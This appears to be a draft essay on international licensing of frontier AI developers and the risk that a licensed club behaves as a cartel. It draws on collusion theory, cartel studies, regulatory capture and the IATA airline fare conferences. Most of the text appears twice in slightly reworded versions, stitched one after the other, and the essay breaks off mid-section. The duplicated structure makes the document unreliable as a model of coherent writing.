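# Cartels and closed entry among internationally licensed AI developers

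## What an international AI licence would be, and what makes a cartel hold

A frontier developer is a company or state body that builds AI models at or near the highest current capability. Since 2023, researchers and some of these developers have proposed that governments license frontier developers, much as they license airlines, banks and drug makers, and that countries agree on common rules for the licences. Proponents fear that the most capable models could help people build weapons or break into computer systems, or could escape their makers' control, and they want a regulator to examine such a model before it does harm.

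A cartel is an agreement among competitors to fix prices, limit output, divide markets or keep others out. Antitrust law, which protects competition, forbids most cartels because buyers pay more and get less. A safety licence has nothing to do with prices on its face, but it determines who may compete and gives the licensed firms a standing reason to meet. The concern is that a licensing club, the limited group of developers that an international agreement allows to build frontier models, would use its position as a cartel would.

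No international AI licence exists, but there are several proposed designs. The United States has an arrangement for reviewing models before release, which its government calls voluntary and critics call licensing.

### What the proposals say

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying states and leaving them to license firms. A new International AI Organization would audit each country's laws and its capacity to enforce them, as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation regulators. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organization could make these bans a condition of certification. International agreements usually suffer because they rely on states volunteering to punish defectors,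 but under this rule it would take political effort for a member to avoid punishing one.

Beneath the certificate, Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of national licence:

- A licence for any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The developer would file its training methods, data and planned hardware with the regulator before building the system.
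- A licence for the firms that train such models.
- A licence for data centres above roughly 1,000 advanced chips. Their operators could not sell computing power to unlicensed firms or for unlicensed projects, and would have to account for every such chip they buy.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would monitor individual developers and data centres and might eventually inspect them. Under an accompanying Secure Chips Agreement, members would export the best AI chips only to countries that comply with the agency's safeguards. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that lost its supply could not rely on a stockpile for long. Belfield expects this kind of oversight to concentrate on "5-10 of the biggest companies in the world", and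 he thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely than a universal one. He also explores a far more concentrated arrangement, in which a single US-led public-private project would carry out frontier training for the allied countries and in time absorb the remaining projects.

Both designs assume a national licensing regime. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes one in which developers would need a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially another to develop it. Licences would carry conditions such as security against theft and a risk assessment before training starts, and would be required only for the highest-risk activities. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the process into hardware, training and deployment, and shows how each stage could carry its own licence. For example, Microsoft would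 need one for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to sell it.

Competition gets little attention in this literature. Belfield leaves antitrust out of his account of domestic rules. Anderljung and colleagues say that regulation can increase the power of incumbents and that its designers should actively counter this. They suggest subsidies to help smaller organisations comply. Smith warns that overbroad rules could lock in a handful of powerful companies. Neither Smith nor Anderljung and colleagues discuss what companies would do once locked in.

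### The American framework of 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is the nearest thing to a frontier licence now operating. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section setting up this process authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

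According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, the Commerce Department applied export controls on June 12 to Mythos and Fable, two new models from the developer Anthropic. The department had told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from the models, and the company withdrew both because it could not reliably do so (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, 2026). According to the same Center for American Progress account, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 two weeks later only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The agencies finished the framework in August, but CBS News found that it was still unpublished on September 10 (*White House framework for testing AI models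 remains hidden*, 2026).

Whether this amounts to licensing depends on how the word is defined. No statute makes a developer wait for permission, and the reviews are voluntary. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) quotes advocates who want Congress to make them mandatory. Reddy argues that developers still have strong incentives to take part. The test is secret, so a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by participating, and the government's say over trusted partners makes participation a commercial advantage. He thinks a laboratory is unlikely to decline after what happened to Anthropic. The record covers only two developers in one summer, but it does show that the government could hold back a finished product without a licensing law. This discretion is troubling for competition because, as the Center for American Progress points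 out, a president could restrict one company's model while letting a competitor release its own.

### A cap, or a standard anyone may pass

An international licence could be based on a cap or a standard. A cap fixes the number of licensees, so a capable newcomer must wait for a place to open, however safe its models are. A standard sets requirements, and any developer that meets them gets a licence. The licences that Trager, Anderljung and Smith describe are based on standards, as Belfield's agency's would be. Belfield's single allied project is in effect a cap of one.

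A cap and a standard have quite different economic effects. A cap makes licences scarce, which gives their holders rent, meaning profit above what they would earn if others could freely compete with them. Price regulation can take away some of that rent, but holders still have a strong interest in keeping the number of licences from rising. A standard creates no such scarcity by itself, but it can drift towards a cap if compliance costs more than a newcomer can raise, if licensees help to write it, or if outsiders cannot read it, as with the classified American test. The compute threshold also matters. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the illustrative threshold in Trager and colleagues' scheme. If left unadjusted, a threshold that low would bring in firms well behind the frontier, which could least afford the paperwork.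 Trager and colleagues say that regulators would have to move it over time.

Either design would enter a market that already has few companies. The Center for American Progress counts three American laboratories with a clear lead, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It names five other companies developing frontier models: Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. SpaceX, which signed the White House's AI accord in September, brings the total to nine, within Belfield's range of five to ten.

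Sources disagree about how hard it would be for new developers to enter the market. Belfield thinks that if costs keep rising, no start-up, academic group or open-source group will be able to pay for a frontier training run. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology in the GPT-4 era, argued the reverse. It estimated that Falcon, a capable model of the time, cost under a million dollars. Falcon was an open-weight model, meaning that its developer published the trained parameters so that others could run and modify it. Both claims can be true, because reaching a given level of capability gets cheaper every year while staying at the frontier gets more expensive. A club of licensed developers could therefore charge what it liked only for things its models can do that published ones cannot yet do. This would give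 it a commercial reason, besides any safety reason, to want rules against publishing weights.

### How a cartel holds together

When several firms sell the same product, competition pushes the price down towards cost. If they all agree to charge what a monopolist would, they share the largest profit the market can yield, but each can earn more by slightly undercutting the others and taking their customers. A cartel's members must therefore agree on terms, detect cheating, make cheating unprofitable, and keep out newcomers who are not part of the agreement. Firms sometimes manage this without communicating. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007) define tacit collusion as coordination that raises prices or profits without an explicit agreement.

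A standard game theory model shows when a firm gains by cheating on a cartel. It has *n* firms with identical products and costs. In each period every firm sets a price, buyers go to the cheapest, and firms tied for the lowest price split the sales equally. *M* is the monopoly profit for one period, and *d*, between 0 and 1, is the weight a firm gives to a dollar of profit next period compared with a dollar now. Every firm charges the monopoly price as long as everyone else has, and if anyone ever undercuts, all firms sell at cost forever after.

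A firm that stays loyal earns its share in every period:

M/n + d·M/n + d²·M/n + … = (M/n) / (1 − d)

A firm that cheats undercuts by a hair, takes almost the whole of *M* once, and earns nothing afterwards. Loyalty pays when (M/n) / (1 − d) is at least *M*. Dividing both sides by *M* and rearranging gives:

d ≥ 1 − 1/n

*M* has dropped out because a richer market raises the rewards for loyalty and cheating in the same proportion, so market size doesn't affect how easily the cartel holds. The number of firms and their patience do. The weight *d* corresponds to an interest rate *r* through d = 1/(1 + r), so the condition becomes r ≤ 1/(n − 1).

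| Number of firms | Least weight on next period | Highest interest rate per period at which the cartel holds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.95 | about 5% |

Three firms can sustain the monopoly price even if they are very impatient, but twenty can do so only if they value next period's profit almost as much as this period's.

A "period" in this model is the time rivals take to notice a price cut and respond, so the speed of detection matters as much as the number of firms. At an interest rate of 10% a year, firms that catch cheating within a quarter could sustain a cartel of up to 42. If detection takes a year, the limit is 11, and if it takes two years, 5. The condition shows only that a cartel can hold. Members must still settle on the same price and believe that a breach would start a price war.

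### What a licence would add

A licence could help with each of the four jobs. A cap directly limits *n*, and cutting *n* from twenty firms to five lowers the necessary weight from 0.95 to 0.80. A cap also excludes newcomers, the job private cartels find hardest. Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, data centres would turn away unlicensed customers and governments would block imports from outside, which no private cartel could arrange.

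Companies can reach agreements more easily when they meet. Six companies signed the White House accord, a one-page voluntary commitment to internal controls and outside audits described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that they had committed to meet regularly. On December 3 they met officials to set dates for their controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These accounts contain no indication that anyone discussed prices. But safety talks naturally cover when models are released and what they may do, and an agreement to release less, or later, restricts output whatever its motive. The 2026 proposal for laboratories to slow down together raises this problem.

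Safety monitoring and cartel policing overlap most in detecting violations. Developers post many of their prices openly, so a rival can see a public price cut the same day. It cannot easily see private discounts, or how much computing power a competitor is putting into its next model. A licensing regime would collect information about computing power, covering planned training runs, hardware and chip purchases. Belfield would protect trade secrets, including a model's design, with cryptographic checks that show an auditor whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing. The checks would still reveal how much computing power a developer uses, which a cartel that restricts output needs to track. How much this helps a cartel depends largely on whether the regulator keeps the figures confidential or other licensees can see them, for instance through a published registry.

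Jun Zhou studied 135 cartels that the European Commission had uncovered since 1980 to test whether they lasted longer when members exchanged private information after the agreement and made payments to each other based on it. The raw data showed no significant relation. But cartels choose whether to exchange information, and the ones in trouble may need it most, which would hide a real benefit. Zhou used language differences between the firms to correct for that choice, and the corrected tests were consistent with information exchange making cartels last longer. The correction assumes that language affects a cartel's duration only through information exchange, which may not hold, since firms without a common language may also bargain worse.

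Finally, a cartel can punish a defector without a price war. A licensee could complain to the regulator about the defector's safety record, and losing a licence or a chip supply would hurt it far more than losing some customers.

### How long cartels last

Many cartels survive, although economists long doubted that they could withstand the temptation to cheat. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed a wide range of studies in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and found that cartels last about five years on average. Most are either short-lived or long-lived, so few last close to the average. The reasons cartels end are more relevant to a licensing club than how long they last. Cheating and poor monitoring end some cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow find that the biggest challenges are entry by newcomers and the need to adjust the agreement when economic conditions change. The survivors tend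 to have organisations flexible enough to renegotiate, and some take steps to raise barriers to entry.

In a later paper, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2011) found that cartels with a compensation scheme, a plan for handling swings in demand, were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. This fits the model above, in which the threat of punishment holds a cartel together only as long as nobody has to carry it out. They also found that cartels became more likely to collapse after 1995, when competition authorities stepped up enforcement against international cartels.

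All these figures come from detected cartels. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports that most published estimates put the share of cartels that authorities detect at between 10 and 33 percent, and the undetected majority may behave differently. A licensing club would also differ from nearly all the detected cartels because it would exist lawfully. If the entry of new firms is the most common cause of cartel collapse, a lawful cap on entry removes that cause.

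George Stigler made a similar argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He proposed that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and that any industry with enough political power will ask the state to control entry. Economists had commonly treated regulation as something the state imposes on an industry to protect the public. Stigler reasoned that a rule against newcomers is worth a great deal to each of a few firms and costs each of millions of customers very little, so only the firms organise. The usual term is now regulatory capture, which means that a regulator has come to serve the firms it regulates, often by protecting them from newcomers.

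AI as Normal Technology applied the term to the developers' lobbying for licences. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to win rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat", Baker Botts reports. The authorship of the proposals gives Stigler's view some support, because Trager's co-authors include two Microsoft employees and Anderljung's include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But most of the others worked at universities and research institutes, and Anderljung's paper recommends protections against capture. Stigler's theory predicts who will support a licence and how it may decay, but not whether the danger that the licence addresses is real.

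### Why frontier developers might collude badly

The condition d ≥ 1 − 1/n assumes an unchanging product and identical firms, and AI development is far from meeting either assumption. Suppose again that the interest rate is 10% and cheating takes a year to detect, but add a 30% chance each year that a new model makes the old agreement worthless. The effective weight on next year's profits, d, then falls from 0.91 to 0.64, and the largest group that can hold the monopoly price falls from eleven firms to two.

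Unequal profit shares also make a cartel harder to sustain. A firm with a share *s* of the cartel's profit stays loyal only if *d* is at least 1 − *s*, because it compares that share with the whole market it could take by cheating. Three firms that split the profit 60, 30 and 10 need a *d* of at least 0.90, the same as ten equal firms. The larger members can keep the smallest loyal by letting it sell more, but then they have to agree on how much. Unequal costs add to the difficulty because the lowest-cost producer prefers a lower price than the others do, and the threat of a price war deters it less because it would still make money in one.

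I think this is a strong reason to doubt that licensed developers would soon settle on common prices, but a weaker reason to think they would never collude.

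## What an international AI licence would be, and what makes a cartel hold

A frontier developer is a company or state body that builds AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Since 2023, researchers and some frontier developers have proposed that governments license such developers, much as they license airlines, banks and drug makers, and that countries agree on common rules for the licences. Proponents fear that the most capable models could help people build weapons or break into computer systems, or could escape their makers' control, and they want a regulator to examine such a model before it does harm.

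A cartel is an agreement among competitors to fix prices, limit output, divide markets or keep others out. Antitrust law forbids most cartels because buyers pay more and get less. A safety licence determines who may compete and gives the licensed firms a continuing reason to meet, even if its terms don't mention prices. The concern is that a licensing club, the limited group of developers that an international agreement allows to build frontier models, would use its position to act like a cartel.

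No international AI licence exists, though several designs have been proposed. The United States has an arrangement for reviewing models before release. The government says it is voluntary, but critics describe it as licensing.

### What the proposals say

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying states and leaving the licensing of firms to them. A new International AI Organization would audit each country's laws and its capacity to enforce them, as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation regulators. Countries inside the scheme would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organization could also make these bans a condition of certification. International agreements are usually weakened by their reliance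 on some state volunteering to punish a defector. This rule would make punishment the default, so a member would have to spend political effort to avoid it.

Beneath the certificate, Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of national licence:

- A licence for any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The developer would file its training methods, data and planned hardware with the regulator before building the system.
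- A licence for the firms that train such models.
- A licence for data centres above roughly 1,000 advanced chips. Their operators could not sell computing power to unlicensed firms or for unlicensed projects, and would have to account for every such chip they buy.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes more direct oversight of firms. His International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor individual developers and data centres and might eventually inspect them. Under an accompanying Secure Chips Agreement, members would export the best AI chips only to countries that comply with the agency's safeguards. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that loses its supply cannot rely on a stockpile for long. Belfield expects this kind of oversight to concentrate on "5-10 of the biggest companies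 in the world", and he thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely than a universal one. He also explores a far more concentrated arrangement, in which a single US-led public-private project would carry out frontier training for the allied countries and eventually absorb the remaining projects.

Both designs assume a national licensing regime. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially another to develop it, with conditions such as security against theft and a risk assessment before training starts. The paper would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the process into hardware, training and deployment, and shows how each could have its own licence. Microsoft would need a licence for a data centre,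 and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to sell it.

Competition gets little attention in this literature. Belfield leaves antitrust out of his account of domestic rules. Anderljung and colleagues say in passing that regulation can increase the power of incumbents. They say its designers should actively counter this, and they suggest subsidies to help smaller organisations comply. Smith warns, also in passing, that overbroad rules could lock in a handful of powerful companies.

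### The American framework of 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, signed June 2, 2026), is the nearest thing to a frontier licence now operating. It directs the security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer may also work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section setting out this process authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

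The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a critical account of what followed in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, two new models from Anthropic. The department had told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from the models, and the company withdrew both because it could not reliably do so (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, 2026). Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The administration finished the framework in August, but CBS News found it still unpublished on September 10 (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

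Whether this counts as licensing depends on the definition. The order does not require developers to wait for permission, and Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) quotes advocates who want Congress to make the reviews mandatory. Reddy argues that developers have incentives to take part anyway. The test is secret, so a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by taking part, and the government's say over trusted partners makes participation a commercial advantage. He thinks a laboratory is unlikely to decline after what happened to Anthropic. The record covers only two developers in one summer, but it shows that the government could hold back a finished product without a licensing law. The government's discretion is troubling for competition because, as the Center for American Progress points out, a president could restrict one company's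 model while letting a competitor release its own.

### A cap, or a standard anyone may pass

An international licence could use a cap or a standard. A cap fixes the number of licensees, so a capable newcomer stays out until a place opens, however safe its models are. Under a standard, any developer that meets the requirements gets a licence. Trager, Anderljung and Smith describe licences based on a standard. Belfield's agency would apply a standard too, while his single allied project is in effect a cap of one.

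A cap makes each licence scarce, which gives its holder rent, or profit above what the firm would earn if others could freely compete with it. Price regulation can take away some of that rent, but holders still have a strong interest in keeping the number of licences from rising. A standard does not create this scarcity by itself, but it can become more like a cap if compliance costs more than a newcomer can raise, if the licensees help to write it, or if outsiders cannot read it, as with the classified American test. The level of the threshold also matters. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the illustrative threshold in Trager and colleagues' scheme. A threshold that low, left unadjusted, would cover firms well behind the frontier, which could least afford the paperwork. Trager and colleagues do say that regulators would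 have to move it over time.

Either design would apply to a market that already has few companies. The Center for American Progress says three American laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a clear lead. It names five other companies developing frontier models: Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. SpaceX, which signed the White House's AI accord in September, brings the total to nine, within Belfield's range of five to ten.

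People disagree about how far cost keeps new developers out. Belfield thinks that if costs keep rising, no start-up, academic group or open-source group will be able to pay for a frontier training run. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written in the GPT-4 era for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argued the reverse from the cost of Falcon, a capable model of the time, which it put at under a million dollars. Falcon was an open-weight model, meaning that its developer published the trained parameters so that others could run and modify it. The two claims are compatible, because reaching a given level of capability gets cheaper every year while staying at the frontier gets more expensive. A cartel could therefore charge freely only for what its models can do that published ones cannot yet do, and it would have a commercial reason, in addition to any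 safety reason, to want rules against publishing weights.

### How a cartel holds together

When several firms sell the same product, competition pushes the price down towards cost. If they all agree to charge the monopoly price, they share the largest profit the market can yield, but each could then earn more by cutting its price slightly and taking the others' customers. A cartel's members must therefore agree on terms, notice when somebody cheats, make cheating unprofitable, and keep out newcomers who are outside the agreement. Firms sometimes manage this without communicating. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) defines tacit collusion as coordination that raises prices or profits without any explicit agreement.

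A standard game theory model shows when a cartel member gains by cheating. In the model, *n* firms have identical products and costs. Each period, every firm sets a price, buyers choose the cheapest, and firms tied for the lowest price split the sales equally. The monopoly profit for one period is *M*, and *d*, between 0 and 1, is the weight a firm gives to a dollar of profit next period compared with a dollar now. Each firm's strategy is to charge the monopoly price until a firm undercuts it, then sell at cost forever.

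A firm that stays loyal earns its share in every period:

M/n + d·M/n + d²·M/n + … = (M/n) / (1 − d)

A firm that cheats undercuts by a hair, takes almost the whole of *M* once, and earns nothing afterwards. Loyalty pays when (M/n) / (1 − d) is at least *M*. Dividing both sides by *M* and rearranging gives:

d ≥ 1 − 1/n

A richer market makes the cartel neither easier nor harder to hold, because it raises the rewards for loyalty and cheating in the same proportion, so *M* drops out of the condition. Whether the cartel holds depends on the number of firms and their patience. If we write the weight *d* as 1/(1 + r), where *r* is the corresponding interest rate, the condition becomes r ≤ 1/(n − 1).

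| Number of firms | Least weight on next period | Highest interest rate per period at which the cartel holds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.95 | about 5% |

Three firms can sustain the monopoly price even if they are very impatient, but twenty can do so only if they value the next period almost as much as this one.

A "period" in this model is the time rivals take to notice a price cut and respond, so faster detection lets a larger cartel hold. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a cartel of up to 42 firms could hold if they catch cheating within a quarter. The limit falls to 11 if detection takes a year, and to 5 if it takes two. Meeting the condition means only that a cartel can hold. Members still have to settle on the same price and believe that a breach would lead to a price war.

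### What a licence would add

A cap on licences directly lowers *n*. With five firms instead of twenty, the weight each firm must place on future profits for a cartel to hold falls from 0.95 to 0.80. A cap also keeps newcomers out, which private cartels find hard to do themselves. If governments added a cap to the enforcement measures in Trager and colleagues' scheme, data centres would turn away unlicensed customers and customs officers would stop imports from outside the scheme.

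Companies can reach agreements more easily when they meet. Six companies signed the White House accord, a one-page voluntary commitment to internal controls and outside audits described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They also agreed to meet regularly, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On December 3 they met with officials to set dates for their controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone discussed prices. But safety talks naturally cover when models are released and what they may do, and an agreement to release less, or later, restricts output whatever its motive. The 2026 proposal for laboratories to slow down together raises this problem.

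Monitoring developers for safety is close to the same activity as detecting cheating in a cartel. Developers post many of their prices openly, so a rival can see a public price cut the same day. It cannot easily see private discounts, or how much computing power a competitor is putting into its next model. A licensing regime would collect information on computing power, including planned training runs, hardware and chip purchases. Belfield proposes protecting trade secrets with cryptographic checks that show an auditor whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing. These checks would hide a model's design but still reveal the quantity of computing, which a cartel that restricts output needs to monitor. How much this would help a cartel depends largely on whether the figures stay with the regulator or reach other licensees, for instance through a published registry.

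Jun Zhou studied 135 cartels that the European Commission had uncovered since 1980, to test whether they lasted longer when members exchanged such information after the agreement and made transfers to each other based on it. The raw data showed no significant relation, but cartels in trouble may need the information most, which would hide a real benefit. Zhou used language differences between the firms to correct for this, and the corrected results were consistent with information exchange making cartels last longer. The correction assumes that language differences affect how long a cartel lasts only through information exchange. That may not hold, since firms without a common language may also bargain worse.

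Cartel members could also punish a firm that breaks the agreement without starting a price war. A licensee could complain to the regulator about the firm's safety record, and losing a licence or a chip supply would hurt the firm far more than losing some customers.

### How long cartels last

Many cartels survive, although many economists have assumed that the temptation to cheat undoes most of them. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews a wide range of studies and reports that cartels last about five years on average. Durations cluster around a short life and a long one, so the average may describe few actual cartels. The reasons cartels end are more relevant to a licensing club. Cheating and poor monitoring end some, but Levenstein and Suslow find that the biggest challenges are entry by newcomers and the need to adjust the agreement when economic conditions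 change. Cartels with organisations flexible enough to adjust are more likely to survive, and sophisticated ones also take steps to raise barriers to entry, meaning anything that stops a capable newcomer from competing.

In later work, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with a compensation scheme, meaning a plan for handling swings in demand, were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. This is consistent with the model above, in which the threat of punishment holds a cartel together only as long as nobody has to carry it out. They also found that cartels became more likely to end after 1995, when competition authorities stepped up enforcement against international ones.

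These figures rely heavily on detected cartels. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports that most published estimates put the share of cartels detected at between 10 and 33 percent, and the undetected majority may behave differently. A licensing club would also differ from most detected cartels because it would be lawful. If entry is one of the two main threats to a cartel, a lawful cap on entry removes that threat.

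George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, contrary to the common view that the state imposes it to protect the public. He proposed that any industry with enough political power will ask the state to control entry. A rule against newcomers is worth a great deal to each of a few firms but costs each of millions of customers very little, so the firms organise to get it while the customers have little reason to organise against it. This is now usually called regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator has come to serve the firms it regulates, often by protecting them from newcomers.

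AI as Normal Technology applied the term to the lobbying for AI licences. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to win rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat". The authorship of the licensing proposals gives Stigler's theory some support, since Trager's co-authors include two Microsoft employees and Anderljung's include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. However, most of the others worked at universities and research institutes, and Anderljung's paper recommends protections against capture. Stigler's theory predicts who will support a licence and how it may decay, but it cannot settle whether the danger that the licence addresses is real.

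### Why frontier developers might collude badly

The condition d ≥ 1 − 1/n assumes that the product never changes and that all firms are alike. AI development is far from meeting either assumption. Suppose again an interest rate of 10% and a year to detect cheating, and add a 30% chance each year that a developer's new model makes the existing agreement worthless. The effective weight on next year then falls from 0.91 to 0.64, and the largest group that can hold the monopoly price falls from eleven firms to two.

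Unequal profit shares also make a cartel harder to sustain. A firm with a share *s* of the cartel's profit keeps to the agreement only if *d* is at least 1 − *s*, because it compares its share with the whole market it could take by cheating. Three firms that split the profit 60, 30 and 10 need a weight of 0.90, the same as ten equal firms. Larger members can keep the smallest in the cartel by giving it more sales, but they have to agree on how much. Unequal costs are also a problem, because the producer with the lowest costs prefers a lower price than the others do. The threat of a price war also deters it less, since it would still make money in one.

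This is a strong reason to doubt that licensed developers would soon agree on common prices, but a weaker reason to think they never would, because they partly control the pace of change. If they agreed to release models more slowly, for safety or any other reason, their products would also become stable enough for them to fix prices.

Real cartels are often larger and more unequal than theory suggests. The economists Stephen Davies and Matthew Olczak found that prosecuted cartels have six members on average, often more, and that the members often differ considerably in size. This contrasts sharply with experimental findings on tacit collusion. A plausible reason is that communication lets firms share out customers and settle grievances, which they cannot do by only watching each other. Davies and Olczak caution that their evidence is indirect. Large and unequal groups may also get caught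 more often, since each extra member is another firm that can confess.

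## The airline fare conferences: a price cartel that governments approved

For about six decades, airlines that competed on international routes agreed on fares through the International Air Transport Association (IATA), and governments approved them. IATA was a trade association whose members carried about 90 percent of international air traffic by around 1970. The same governments decided which airlines could fly, so the arrangement combined price fixing with closed entry. It grew out of a treaty conference that reached agreement on safety but not on economics.

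### Why governments let airlines set fares

In November 1944, representatives of 52 nations met in Chicago to plan postwar civil aviation. They set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which Trager and colleagues take as a model for AI. They agreed on technical rules but not on how often airlines could fly or what they could charge. Prabhu (1972), in *International Freight Rate Regulation*, traces the split to the condition of each country's airlines. The United States came out of the war with a large modern fleet and long experience of ocean flying, and it wanted airlines to operate without limits. Britain wanted an international agency to allocate capacity (the number of seats on each route) by formula.

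The two countries settled their dispute in Bermuda in February 1946. Airlines could decide how much capacity to offer, and governments could object afterwards. IATA, which the airlines had founded the year before, would set fares, subject to both governments' approval. The Americans got most of the freedom they wanted on capacity, and the British got price controls. Other countries copied the agreement, and IATA describes it as the benchmark for almost 4,000 bilateral air agreements since.

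American airlines needed legal protection to attend the conferences, because US courts condemn price-fixing among competitors under the per se rule without hearing any justification. The Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, gave the conferences immunity from antitrust law in 1946. The Board also kept new trunk airlines out of the domestic market for forty years.

IATA says that governments insisted on overseeing fares but could not, in practice, work them out themselves. It says the conferences aimed to prevent cut-throat competition and to set fares as low as possible for passengers. These aims conflicted whenever one airline could make money at a fare that another could not. Airline executives had to choose between the two aims, and governments owned most of their airlines.

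### How the conferences worked

IATA divided the world into three areas: the Western Hemisphere; Europe, Africa and the Middle East; and Asia, Australia and the Pacific. Each area had its own traffic conference, and the three usually met at the same place and time. Sheehan (1953), in *International Air Transport Association (IATA)*, reports that the association had 67 member airlines and that its 1952 meeting at Cannes lasted 37 days.

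Every airline had one vote, whatever its size, and a fare passed only if the vote was unanimous. The fare then went to the airlines' governments, which normally approved it because they had already told their airlines what to seek. If an airline or a government blocked a fare, IATA called another meeting to look for a compromise. If that failed, the result was an "open rate", meaning no agreed fare was in force. Prabhu reports that open rates never led to a price war, apparently because the airlines tacitly kept charging the last fares they had agreed.

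Air cargo had a faster procedure, which shows how much control rivals had over each other's prices. An airline that wanted a special low rate for a type of goods could cable its proposal to the other airlines flying between the countries concerned. Any one of them could block the rate by objecting within seven days. If none did, the airline could charge it provisionally from the eighth day.

An Enforcement Section under IATA's director general policed the agreements. Penalties ran from a mild warning to a fine of up to $25,000 per offence and, in extreme cases, suspension. In Southern Cross Review's *The Rise and Fall of the Airlines*, a former compliance officer says that inspectors trained for a month in New York, helped with a couple of minor investigations, and then moved alone to a country where they had no office and often did not speak the language. IATA also signed a single standard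 contract with each of about 7,000 travel agents. Sheehan presents this as a way to save paperwork, but it also gave IATA direct power over the people best placed to pass on secret discounts.

In the cartel model described earlier, 67 equal firms facing an interest rate of 10% a year could sustain the monopoly price only if they caught and answered cheating within about eight weeks. IATA's task was easier because far fewer than 67 airlines flew any one route. It could also fine a single cheat without starting a price war that would hurt everyone. Private cartels in most countries lack this option because no court will enforce their fines. IATA's members accepted fines as a condition of belonging to an association that dozens of air treaties named.

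### What counted as a sandwich

Competitors that have agreed on a price still want each other's customers, so they compete on whatever the agreement leaves open. Suppose airlines agree on a fare of $250 for a seat that costs $200 to provide. An airline that spends $10 more per passenger on food still makes $40 on everyone it attracts from a rival. The rivals then improve their food too, and the spending can continue until it uses up most of the $50 margin. To protect that margin, the airlines also have to agree on food.

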